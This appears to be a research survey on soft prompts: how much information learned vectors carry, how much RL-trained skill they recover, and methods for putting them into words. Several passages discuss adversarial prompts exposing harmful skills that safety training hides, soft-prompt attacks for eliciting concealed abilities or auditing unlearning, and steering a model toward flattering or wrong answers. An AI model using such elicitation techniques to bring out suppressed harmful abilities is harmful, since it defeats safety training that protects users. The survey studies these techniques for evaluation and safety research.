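| A prefix can approximate any continuous function (Petrov and colleagues) | Built for the proof | One head, or T + 2 layers for sequences | Exact numbers, with no limit on length |
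| A soft prompt can make a random network approximate such functions (Hsu and Lai) | Random weights | One layer | Exact numbers, longer for finer approximation |
| Memory has a ceiling (Meyer and colleagues) | Any given model | Any | Limited length, fixed tolerance for errors |
| One vector can hold a long text (the "cramming" experiments) | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 32 layers | Ordinary computer precision |

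### What carries over to large models

The attention formula applies to every standard attention layer, including those in large models. It implies much less about large models, though, because many layers follow and because training on text may already have produced most of the attention patterns a task requires. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they found in experiments extend to large models. The universality theorems show that some networks can be prompted to do almost anything, but Petrov's thesis lists as an open question whether training on internet text produces such a network. The thesis also leaves out rounding errors and the normalization steps that keep vectors from growing freely in real models.

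Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to beat hard ones in the largest models too, given enough training data. The coin experiments make this plausible but can't show how large the advantage would be for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

This difference in capacity also affects what we can conclude when a prompt works. Petrov and colleagues argue that since prompts can't teach new skills, successful adversarial prompts show that safety training hides harmful skills instead of removing them. This inference is reasonable for short written prompts. Twenty tokens from Llama's vocabulary carry at most 340 bits, so most of a long and competent answer must come from the model's weights. Twenty free vectors could carry 160,000 bits if each held as much as in the cramming experiments, so a soft prompt that produces a harmful skill may have supplied part of that skill itself.

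The same doubt applies when soft prompts recover abilities that a large model gained from further training, as Zhang and colleagues report, because their prompts are large enough to hold a good deal of new information. One check would be to train a soft prompt of the same size on a copy of the model with random weights. If that prompt failed, the original must depend on something the model had learned, although it could still have added information of its own.

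## Trained behaviour distilled into a soft prompt

Does a soft prompt bring out a skill the model already has, or supply a new one? The evidence from current models comes mainly from studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and updates to the weights make successful attempts more likely. Zhang and colleagues took a model from before this training, kept its weights frozen, and tested how much of the improvement a soft prompt could reproduce.

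They call the earlier model the student and the improved one the teacher. For each pair, they collected the teacher's answers to problems in its field, kept those that passed an automatic check, and trained 256 vectors to make the student give those answers a high probability. This kind of imitation is usually called distillation.

### How much of the gain a prompt recovers

The study's main measure is recovery, the share of the teacher's gain that the prompted student reaches:

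recovery = (prompted student's score − student's score) / (teacher's score − student's score).

The 23 settings cover math, coding and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps, for example to fix a bug in a large program. Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of them, and in 15 the prompted student did at least as well as the teacher. These are four of the results:

| Teacher | Task | Student (%) | Teacher (%) | Student with soft prompt (%) | Recovery (%) |
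|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B | Math | 76.53 | 90.21 | 89.67 | 96 |
| DeepSWE | Fixing software bugs | 24.90 | 44.05 | 45.65 | 108 |
| MiMo-7B | Coding problems | 50.17 | 52.87 | 52.55 | 88 |
| TMax-27B | Jobs in a computer terminal | 43.45 | 46.07 | 48.69 | 200 |

Recovery is misleading when the teacher gained little, because the formula then divides by a small number. MiMo has the lowest recovery of all 23, yet its prompted student is only 0.32 points behind the teacher, closer than the GPT-OSS student, which has 96% recovery. TMax-27B attempted 89 tasks three times each, so its scores correspond to 116, 123 and 130 successes in 267 attempts. Seven extra successes add 100 percentage points of recovery. Even if the attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, more than the teacher's whole gain. The DeepSWE result is much stronger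 evidence, since the teacher gained 19 points.

The single-prompt results are also somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues picked the best version of each prompt using the same tests they report. In one GPT-OSS run, recovery peaked at 92.6% but ended at 85.7%. This choice can't explain most of the result, though, because single prompts still recovered 92.4% of the gain on average in a later experiment that always used the final version. Picking the best version may help explain why some students beat their teachers, as may noise and training the prompts only on correct answers.

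Short prompts worked too. On GPT-OSS math, 2 vectors recovered 51% of the gain, 8 recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. A prompt's size limits how much of the skill it could have supplied. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, stored about 4,400 bits in one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, or about one bit per number in the vector. At that rate, two GPT-OSS vectors would hold about 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. It's hard to see how a method for solving new competition problems could fit in so little space, so at least half of the gain probably relies on abilities the student already had.

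### Prompts that work when joined

Zhang and colleagues also trained four prompts for one student with 4 billion parameters, each from a different teacher. They trained each prompt separately. In half the examples, they put random text from the same field in front of the prompt so that it would still work after other material. They then placed the prompts one after another, with no further training.

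| Prompts in the input | Average score on four tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.41 |
| Instruction following | 60.99 |
| Science added | 61.67 |
| Code added | 63.67 |
| Math added | 67.83 |

The four teachers averaged 66.61 when each was tested only in its own field. A single model trained to imitate all four scored 67.79.

Much of the benefit of joining the prompts appeared on the science test, where the science prompt alone scored 49.24 and all four together scored 57.77. Removing the math prompt lowered the science score by 6.54 points, so that prompt must have helped with more than math. It also interfered with coding, where the score rose by 1.87 points without it.

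The joined prompts also raised the average score on six tests outside the four fields from 50.3 to 56.6. The score for difficult reasoning rose from 11.1 to 25.8, while the score for trivia answered from memory rose only from 31.5 to 33.5. This suggests that the prompts mostly changed how the model works through a problem, although their training wasn't meant to improve trivia. All these results come from one student and four fields, so they don't show how many prompts one model could combine.

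### What one mathematics prompt changes

To find out what such a prompt does, Zhang and colleagues studied the GPT-OSS math prompt in more detail. They measured the KL gap between the teacher and another model A, which at each position in a text is

KL(teacher ‖ A) = sum over tokens v of T(v) × ln(T(v) / A(v)),

where T(v) and A(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and A give to v as the next token. The gap is zero if the two models make the same prediction.

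The teacher, the student and the prompted student each answered 100 math questions twice. The researchers then ran every model on these answers, without generating new text, and averaged the gap over all positions. On the teacher's answers, the soft prompt reduced the student's gap from 0.225 to 0.030, a reduction of 86.8%. The reduction was 86.5% on the student's own answers, so the result barely depends on which model wrote the text.

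The researchers then looked at the 2,000 positions where the prompt most raised the probability of the next token in the text, and the 2,000 where it most lowered that probability. The prompt most often raised the question mark, "But" and "Check", and most often lowered paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus". Without the prompt, the student tends to state an intermediate result and move on, but with the prompt it questions the result first, as the teacher does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt works mainly by making the student check its intermediate results.

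This evidence does not justify the word "mainly". The 200 teacher answers must contain far more than 2,000 positions, and many small changes elsewhere could together account for more of the 86.8%. Adding up the reduction at the points where checks begin would show how much of the total they account for. We also don't know how much of the gain in accuracy comes from checking. Making the unprompted student start a check wherever the prompted one does would test this.

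Independent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model takes certain steps. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as verifying a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they trained a vector that made the earlier model take that kind of step when added to its internal state, and they used the improved model to determine when to add it. With four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improved models' gain on math tests while changing only 5 to 12% of the tokens. With four models that had learned from another model's written answers, it recovered 11%.

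The earlier models could apparently take most of these steps already. But the improved model was still running alongside and choosing when to take them, so the 76% depends partly on that model's timing. A soft prompt has to get the timing right without that help.

### How an answer uses the prompt

A soft prompt can influence an answer by two routes. The answer's tokens can attend to the prompt directly, or the question's tokens can attend to it and carry its influence to the answer. Zhang and colleagues closed these routes in turn and measured how much of the reduction in the KL gap remained:

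| Tokens that can attend to the soft prompt | Reduction that remains (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer and question | 100 |
| Answer only | 80 |
| Question only | 33 |
| Neither | about 1 |

The prompt therefore acts mostly while the model is writing, and less by changing how the model reads the question. The shares for each route alone add up to more than 100%, so each route can partly replace the other.

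To test whether timing matters, the researchers let only the answer's tokens attend to the prompt and replaced what each token received from it at layer 5 with the average over all the answer's tokens. The remaining reduction fell from 80% to 28%. The prompt has to contribute different things at different points, so a constant push toward words like "But" and "Check" can't explain the effect.

This differs from what Petrov, Torr and Bibi found in small models, where the attention weights over the prompt hardly changed from one input to another. In GPT-OSS, much of the prompt's effect comes from the variation between positions.

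These measurements come from a single prompt and have no confidence intervals. They also don't include a written prompt for comparison, which might show the same split between the routes, so they aren't evidence that soft prompts work differently from words.

### Whether words could have the same effect

If the prompt makes the student check its work, an instruction to do so might have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues put three written instructions where the soft prompt had been and also tried the model's setting for high reasoning effort:

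| Input | Share of the KL gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 86.8 |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1 |
| Longer instruction that adds second methods and edge cases | 1.6 |
| Instruction to read the problem carefully | 1.1 |
| High reasoning effort | 0.0 |

The best instruction did no better than the random token embeddings that the soft prompt started from. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words".

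This could mean that no words describe what the prompt does, or that no written prompt has the same effect. Their own analysis counts against the first reading, since "it makes the model check intermediate results" is a description, though an incomplete one because it doesn't let a reader predict where the checks would come.

The evidence that no written prompt has the same effect is weak, partly because the comparison favors the soft prompt. For answers sampled from the teacher,

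average loss = (the teacher's own uncertainty) + KL(teacher ‖ student),

and training can change only the last term. Apart from details such as the removal of wrong answers, the soft prompt was therefore trained to minimize the very quantity in the table, while nobody optimized the instructions at all.

The KL gap also depends on exact wording. If an instruction made the student write "Let me verify this" where the teacher writes "Check", the student would check its work, but its probabilities wouldn't get closer to the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate the student was with each instruction, so the instructions may have helped more than the table suggests.

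Written prompts can work much better when someone searches for good ones. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues had a language model study records of its attempts and rewrite its instructions, keeping the versions that worked best. With Qwen3 8B, these prompts beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks. On questions that require combining several documents, they raised the score from 42.3 to 62.3, while reinforcement learning raised it to 43.3.

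The exception was AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. The score rose from 27.3 to 32.0 with the written prompt and to 38.0 with reinforcement learning, so the prompt recovered 44% of the gain. That is still far more than 2%, although the 2% refers to KL gap rather than accuracy. AIME problems make up most of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, so they may have tested written instructions on the kind of problem where such instructions help least.

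*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why good written prompts for such problems are hard to find. Prompts' scores differ partly because some prompts are better and partly because the model's answers are random. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems and tries each once, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which hides most differences between prompts. Different prompts also work best on different problems, so a prompt's gains on some problems tend to cancel out its losses on others over a large set.

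Gao and colleagues therefore searched for a prompt using only two AIME problems on which the choice of prompt mattered a lot. The prompt they found also improved results on other reasoning tests and in a larger model. Someone who tries only a few hand-written instructions can easily miss a prompt like this.

A fairer test would optimize a written prompt to reduce the KL gap and allow it at least 256 tokens. The prompt should also include some of the teacher's worked answers as examples, because they show the wording and timing of the checks. If the written prompt still closed only a few percent of the gap, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion would have much stronger support.

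### Counting vectors to measure how accessible a behavior is

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using soft prompts to measure how readily a model shows a behavior. The "conditional distance" to a behavior is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss on the task down to a chosen threshold. If there is no obvious threshold, one can use the number beyond which adding another vector barely lowers the loss. Nordby suggests that a behavior that needs one vector is natural to the model, one that needs many is distant, and one that no number of vectors can produce may be out of reach of any input.

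Researchers could use soft prompts to look for dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Nordby argues that a model would have difficulty hiding an ability from this method because gradient descent works directly on the model's internal calculations.

Nordby tested the idea on small Pythia models. The table shows the loss for different numbers of vectors, using the 160-million-parameter model for chess and the 410-million-parameter one for the other tasks:

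| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token forever | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict the token 8 places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Repetition needed very few vectors. Ordinary text prediction didn't improve at all, as one would expect, since the model was originally trained to do it. Chess kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model had no real chess skill, only mechanisms that the prompt could use.

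Nordby also trained soft prompts to turn the chat version of TinyLlama back into a plain text predictor. A prompt of 64 vectors lowered the chat model's loss from 2.334 to 2.294, below the original model's 2.310 without a prompt. But the same training lowered the original model's loss to 2.285, so about 60% of the chat model's improvement was probably adaptation to the new text. The gap between the two models' losses shrank from 0.025 to 0.009.

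The best number of vectors also depends on training time. In the path-finding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, probably because Nordby lacked the computing power to finish most of the runs.

A more serious problem is that a single vector can carry a lot of information, so a behavior that takes few vectors to produce isn't necessarily natural to the model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts to make models produce facts about invented writers. This took about three vectors on average, whether the model had never learned the facts, had learned them, or had learned them and then undergone a procedure meant to remove them. When they trained the prompts for longer, one or two vectors were enough in every case. A single vector could also produce a string of 150 random characters that no model could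 have learned beforehand.

Tarasov and colleagues confirm this capacity with a stricter test. The earlier prompts for 1,568 tokens predicted 99.96% of them correctly when the model was given the correct preceding text, but only 40% when it generated the text on its own, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. They still fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector by adding one token at a time and requiring perfect accuracy.

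These vectors lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions when placed before other tasks, and almost destroyed the model's ability to write out answers. But Zhang and colleagues' prompts improved results on most unrelated tests. Testing a prompt on other tasks can distinguish these cases, but the count can't. This objection applies less to Nordby's tasks than to reproducing a fixed text, because most of those tasks require the prompt to work on new inputs.

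Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, use a small prompt of fixed size instead of counting vectors. They train 10 vectors for 80 steps so that a model that knows an answer doesn't lose points for giving it in the wrong format. In tests on seven models and seven datasets, soft-prompt scores for models with only their original training predicted how those models would rank after further training better than scores from ordinary prompts did, with or without examples.

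The study also measured knowledge and format separately. In a blog post about it, Erkan reports that knowledge stayed flat during training while correct formatting rose to 90–100%. This is more direct evidence than the prompt's small size that it added no knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' task scores don't separate the two, so part of their gains may also come from better formatting, particularly in agent tasks, where a badly formed command can fail even if the plan is sound.

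## Attempts to put soft prompts into words

After trying three written instructions, Zhang and colleagues concluded that their mathematics prompt couldn't be put into words. Other researchers have instead tried to derive words from the learned vectors. They couldn't rely on the tokens nearest to the vectors, because training can produce vectors whose nearest tokens spell out almost any text.

The two main ways to check the resulting description are to compare it with the true task and to give it to the model as an ordinary prompt in place of the vectors. The results can differ because the model may perform poorly with an accurate description or well with a strange one.

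### Sums of words and prompts trained to be readable

Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, read each learned vector p as a weighted sum of token embeddings:

p ≈ r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + r_V e_V.

One method writes a soft prompt vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings and takes the words with the largest weights as its description. BERT-base, the model studied, has 30,522 tokens but only 768 numbers per embedding, so there are far more weights to choose than equations to satisfy. If the weights can be positive or negative, almost any vector, even a random one, can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the words are meaningful.

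Ju and colleagues chose among the sums by allowing only positive weights and only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data. They also penalized weight on any token that changed BERT's predictions when it replaced the learned vector. When they tested this method on the vectors of known words, "What" received 41% of the weight for its own vector, but "exactly" received less than 1% for its own, and "completely" received more.

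On film reviews, the sums for three learned vectors gave an accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 78.4% for the vectors themselves and about 50% for their nearest tokens. The words in the sums included "something", "drama", "taste" and "quality". But across four datasets, the average squared distance to the learned vectors was only 4 to 11% smaller for the sums than for the nearest tokens. The sums may therefore form a new prompt with a similar effect, and their words needn't describe the original prompt.

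Ju and colleagues took words like "taste" as a sign that the prompt responded to opinions about anything. To test this, they added "The food tastes delicious" to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78% to 52%, and for a prompt trained on the full dataset, it fell from 87% to under 3%. The prompt clearly didn't separate opinions about films from opinions about food. But all three sentences they tried contained words from the description, so we can't tell whether the description identified a special weakness or whether any contrary opinion would have had the same effect.

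Another approach is to make the prompt readable during training. Patel and colleagues separate two requirements: the text should work like the prompt ("faithfulness"), and a person should be able to understand it ("scrutability"). A prompt made of real tokens meets the first automatically. For the second, they rewarded low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text predictable. These are their five-token prompts for classifying film reviews with DistilGPT2, a small model:

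| What the search rewarded | Accuracy (%) | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81 | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| Accuracy and predictability | 71 | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| Predictability only | 50 | "Site Style Set Style :" |

The table is weak evidence for the trade-off that Patel and colleagues report between performance and interpretability. The search for the last prompt did not reward accuracy, so chance performance is expected, and the second prompt is hardly easier to understand than the first. With 15 tokens, the search repeated "Site" and "Manager", probably because repetition is easy to predict. The resulting prompt was more predictable but less accurate, and hardly more meaningful. Shi and colleagues had already found fluent prompts that were both effective and related to the task.

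### Copying activations into a request for a description

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, let the model process the soft prompt before trying to read it. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the frozen model on the soft prompt and record the activations at its positions in some layer ℓ.
2. Give the same model a second text, which lists a few other classification tasks with their labels and ends with one placeholder "x" for each learned vector.
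3. In some layer ℓ*, replace the activations of the placeholders with the recorded ones, and let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the soft prompt as a task, it should continue with a description in the same format as the others. For a film-review prompt, one continuation was "Categorize the tone of a text as positive, negative, or neutral".

Ramati and colleagues measured how many of the task's labels each description named and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. The word-overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ratings by four graduate students. The best descriptions named every label. In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, descriptions generally improved with the soft prompt's length and accuracy.

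Guessing could explain some of these successes, since "positive or negative" is an obvious way to continue a list of text-classification tasks, but guesses wouldn't improve as the soft prompt trained. The model also still produced relevant labels when the researchers removed the example tasks. For a prompt that sorts news into world, sports, business and technology, one continuation listed these along with entertainment, politics, science, health, fashion and several more. This suggests that the model recognized that the subject was news but not which four categories the task used.

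The method also depends heavily on which two layers are used. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and report that most produced complete nonsense. They chose the pair whose output best matched the true descriptions, which nobody would have for an unknown prompt. Such a search can make the method look better than it is. If each pair independently had a 1 in 340 chance of producing an irrelevant output that happened to match the truth, a search through all 1,024 would find at least one match 95% of the time. When Kongsomjit and colleagues fixed one pair and used it on new classification tasks, InSPEcT named none of the labels.

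Ramati and colleagues also used the method to look for shortcuts. They trained prompts on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which certain words tend to go with certain labels, and asked the model which features each prompt used. As training went on, these words became more common in the model's replies, while other frequent words became rarer. When one of these words appeared in a reply, the model also tended to overpredict the label associated with it. The replies therefore give information about how the prompt works, beyond the name of the task. However, both the words and the biased predictions may simply increase with training, so the link needs testing on equally trained prompts.

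### A translator trained on other soft prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoided having to choose layers by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take the 20 vectors of a soft prompt as input and write out the task.

For the first translator, the researchers generated 5,500 classification datasets, each with five related labels, and trained a soft prompt on each. On datasets held out from the translator's training, it named 80% of the labels. Given a soft prompt for sorting sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, it named all five instruments, followed by the harp, cello and banjo. A translator that ignored its input would give the same answer for every dataset and almost never be right, so the soft prompts must have contained information about the labels.

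The translator sometimes named every label even when the soft prompt classified only 41% of the sentences correctly. This conflicts with the link that Ramati and colleagues found between accuracy and readability. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt can specify the right task even if the model is bad at it. The labels in some of their sets, such as "pity, empathy, compassion, mercy, sorrow", would be hard for anyone to tell apart.

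A second translator learned from 539 more varied tasks, such as summarizing and writing questions. The researchers gave its descriptions to Llama as prompts for 96 new tasks and scored Llama's output by its overlap with the right answer:

| Prompt | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | about 0.70 |
| True description of the task (measured on the training tasks) | 0.24 |
| Translator's description, best of ten | 0.22 |
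| Translator's description, single attempt | 0.18 |
| InSPEcT's description | about 0.09 |

The translator's descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompt's performance on average, and even the true descriptions kept only about a third, so most of the loss isn't due to bad translation.

Much of the difference in score between a soft prompt and a written description of it may come from the format of the answers. The score is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the right answer have in common, and its usual form penalizes extra words. If the right answer is "plausible" and Llama puts it in a sentence of ten words, the score is only 0.18. Training a soft prompt on hundreds of answers makes Llama leave out the other nine words, but a description may not include that instruction.

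The translator's mistakes can be hard to notice because it writes a fluent description of the wrong task, whereas InSPEcT often produces obviously broken text when it fails. For example, the translator described a prompt for rating films on a five-point scale as one that labels sentences "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO".

The translator's descriptions also can't be expected to show how a prompt does its task. Its training targets were people's descriptions of the tasks, so two prompts for the same task would have the same target even if one of them relied on a shortcut. This training teaches the translator to ignore the difference. Given the discriminatory hiring prompt that Khashabi and colleagues imagined, it would probably describe only the task of ranking job applicants.

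### Asking the model about a new word

A simpler approach is to ask the frozen model what the learned vector means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with a new word, or neologism, that they added to Gemma 3 4B. They trained only the word's embedding, using requests that ended in "Give me a ___ answer" and responses with a certain property, such as flattery.

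They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word. They also asked Gemma twelve open questions and had the larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one long description. To check the results, they replaced the new word with its description and measured how much of the intended change remained, a method they call plug-in evaluation. A score of 0% means Gemma behaves as it normally does, and 100% means the property is as strong as in the training responses.

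| Property of the answers | New word (%) | Long description (%) | First synonym offered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 ("exact") |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 ("unmatched") |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 ("small") |
| Full of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 ("solitary") |
| Average of all seven properties | 92 | 83 | 25 |

Many of the synonyms seem to reflect the word whose embedding the vector started from. The word for short answers started at the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma gave the synonyms "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started at "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Asking for a synonym can thus fail much as looking up the nearest token does, since that also tends to return the starting word.

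Other synonyms are harder to explain. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for a "lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from a median of 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym because it works for the models but makes little sense to people. Using "record" in the same place didn't shorten Gemma's answers at all, so the wording of the rest of the request can't explain the whole effect.

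The long descriptions work far better, but they may not come entirely from the content of Gemma's explanations, because the new word also affects how those explanations are worded. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based part of its summary on how often the explanations used "like". Such a description can be correct even if Gemma has no special insight into the vector.

### Giving the soft prompt a place in a sentence

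Hewitt and colleagues always trained their word inside a sentence. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tests whether this matters, also on Gemma 3 4B. Prompts of four vectors were trained to imitate a known instruction, and were placed either before the user's message or in the blank of a sentence such as "Be ___". The sentence changed during training, for example to "You should ___", so that the vectors couldn't depend on one sentence.

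For the instruction "Be concise", the two versions closed 97% and 99% of the KL gap, so they worked about equally well. Gemma's descriptions of them were very different:

| Target | Vectors in front of the message | Vectors in a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | "Rewrite."; an instruction to continue the text; a confused request for a summary | "Be concise."; "Please be brief and concise." |
| Answer in Spanish | Unclear descriptions, all written in Spanish | "Please respond in Spanish."; "Speak in Spanish." |

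In the Spanish case, putting the vectors in front of the message changed the language of Gemma's description. With the framed vectors, Gemma could describe the instruction in English without following it. The post suggests that a frame gives the vectors a grammatical role that the model can already process.

For the third target, soft prompts were trained to imitate a style produced without a written instruction. Adding a direction to Gemma's activations had made the model write like a brooding literary narrator. The framed soft prompt matched this style less closely, closing 66% of the KL gap compared with 76% for the unframed one, but Gemma described it more clearly. Its answers included "Emulate J.G. Ballard," which fits the style, and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos," which names no real person. The post doesn't report whether using these descriptions as prompts reproduces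 the style.

A sentence frame may not be the only way to provide the necessary context. In a small experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, ten vectors made a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply the numbers in a list without written instructions. The model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts when asked about the vectors alone, but it could often name the operation if the vectors came right before a list of numbers, as in training. One answer for an addition prompt was "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?"

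The wording of the question still mattered. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers produced correct answers 96% of the time, yet the model often misdescribed it as a request to continue a sequence.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also keeps the soft prompt where it was during training, here in the system message. The user's message is "Reply with your system prompt and nothing else." A search then builds a description one sentence at a time, testing each candidate as a system prompt and favoring those with the lowest loss on the training data. The search corrects bad answers, but it could also find a good prompt even when the soft prompt contributes very little.

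### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The Gemma study also looked for signs of the instruction inside the model, using the sparse autoencoders that it had used to detect off-manifold activations. A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, almost all of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …,

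where each fᵢ is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training on ordinary text makes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active. Researchers then label each feature according to the texts that activate it most strongly.

Besides bringing the conciseness prompt's error close to the baseline, the frame lowered the literary narrator's error at layer 17 from 0.209 to 0.053.

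The typed instruction "Be concise" activated 532 features at that layer. The vectors in front of the message shared 5 of these, mostly features for noise and anomalies. The framed vectors shared 36, including features labeled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". For Spanish, the typed instruction activated 210 features, of which the vectors in front of the message shared 10 and the framed vectors shared 27.

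These results suggest that the framed vectors use some of the same internal concepts as the written instruction. But 36 of 532 features is only 7%, even though the soft prompt reproduced the instruction's effect almost completely. Either most of the other features matter little for the effect, or the soft prompt produces it partly in another way.

Counting matches also favors whichever prompt activates more features. For the literary narrator, the vectors in front of the message activated 21 features, all of which were also active in the steered model. The framed version activated 92, of which 73 matched, so the share that matched fell from 100% to 79% even though the count rose. A better baseline would be a framed prompt for an unrelated instruction, since anything placed after "Be" should activate some features for commands. The labels of the shared features are therefore better evidence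 than their number.

Reconstruction error doesn't fully explain the vague descriptions either. The Spanish prompt's error was much closer to that of normal text, even when the prompt was placed in front of the message, yet Gemma failed to describe the prompt clearly. The post calls its evidence preliminary, which seems right, since it comes from three targets and a few answers about each from one small model.

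### Descriptions produced without the soft prompt

A description can be accurate and useful even if the soft prompt did not contribute to it, because the examples, the question or the model's general knowledge may be enough to produce it. One control is to repeat the procedure without the soft prompt and see whether the description gets worse.

*Your Model Already Knows* tried to put into words soft prompts that help a vision-language model find objects in pictures. Asking the model what the vectors meant didn't work, since it usually described the space character they had started from. Instead, the researchers asked it to describe the objects in each training image while the soft prompt was present. The model then condensed these descriptions into one instruction, which the researchers tested without any soft prompt. They also ran the whole procedure with no soft prompt at any stage.

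| Prompt | Average detection score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

At 12.5, the instruction matched the best prompt from a dedicated search method, but this is weak evidence that it translated the soft prompt. Of the 1.7 points gained over the object names, 1.4 came from the recipe and only 0.3 from the soft prompt. Adding the soft prompt improved the instruction on 10 of the 20 datasets, by 1.9 points on average, and worsened it on the other 10, by 1.4 on average. The paper points to larger gains on aerial images and documents, but with such an even split, this could be chance.

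This doesn't show that the soft prompts had no describable content. The model was answering a question about the images, which it could do well without the soft prompts. A question whose answer depends more on the soft prompt would be a better test.

The other methods have less direct protection against this problem:

| Method | How the researchers checked the description | Evidence that it depends on the soft prompt |
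|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of words | Accuracy of the sum as a prompt | The method recovered some known words |
| InSPEcT | Labels named, shared words | Descriptions improved as the prompt trained |
| Translator | Labels named, performance as a prompt | It named different labels for each dataset |
| New word | Performance as a prompt | Gemma also answered the questions without the word, but nobody scored those answers separately |
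| Sentence frames | Comparison with the known instruction | Different prompts got different, fitting descriptions |

The evidence is strongest for the translator, because there are so many possible sets of labels. The evidence for sentence frames is similar, but there is much less of it. Given an empty frame, Gemma might well write "Be concise", which is a common instruction, but it probably wouldn't also write "Speak in Spanish". The post doesn't report what Gemma writes when the frame is empty or filled with random vectors, which would be easy to test.

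### Which failures come from the reading method

The arithmetic prompts show most clearly that a soft prompt's nearest tokens can fail to describe it even when words could. Two prompts were for addition and two for multiplication, each with ten vectors, and all 40 vectors had the same rare musical symbol as their nearest token. The symbol was fairly close to them, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Yet the model could often name the operation when given the vectors followed by numbers. An unreadable list of nearest tokens is therefore poor evidence that a soft prompt has no meaning that words could express.

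Replacing the vectors with those tokens usually loses most of their effect too. The detailed results in *Your Model Already Knows* contradict its summary's claim that most of the improvement survives. Across nine datasets, the average score was 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the soft prompt and 9.9 with the nearest text tokens, so about a quarter of the gain survived. With the nearest image patches, the score was 5.3, worse than with no prompt.

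Soft prompts don't necessarily have off-manifold activations, since a sentence frame largely removed them from the conciseness prompt. Researchers may be able to make soft prompts readable by training them differently, at least for simple instructions.

The amount of detail soft prompts can hold does seem to be a property of the prompts themselves. Chen and colleagues made a single vector reproduce 150 random characters, and a complete description of that vector would have to be at least as long as the string. Soft prompts trained on ordinary tasks may similarly store the exact format of the answers or small patterns in the training data. A sentence can describe the task correctly and leave out all of these details, which is probably one reason even the true descriptions did so much worse than the soft prompts in the translator study.

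But a detail missing from a short description may still be possible to express. Worked examples could show the format, and a longer text could specify more of the behavior. Ramati and colleagues' test shows how much format can matter. A soft prompt classified news with 95% accuracy, but its description, "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment", scored only 8.4% when used as a prompt. Random guessing among the four labels would score 25%, so the model probably wasn't answering with the labels. The description names all four categories but doesn't tell the model to choose one.

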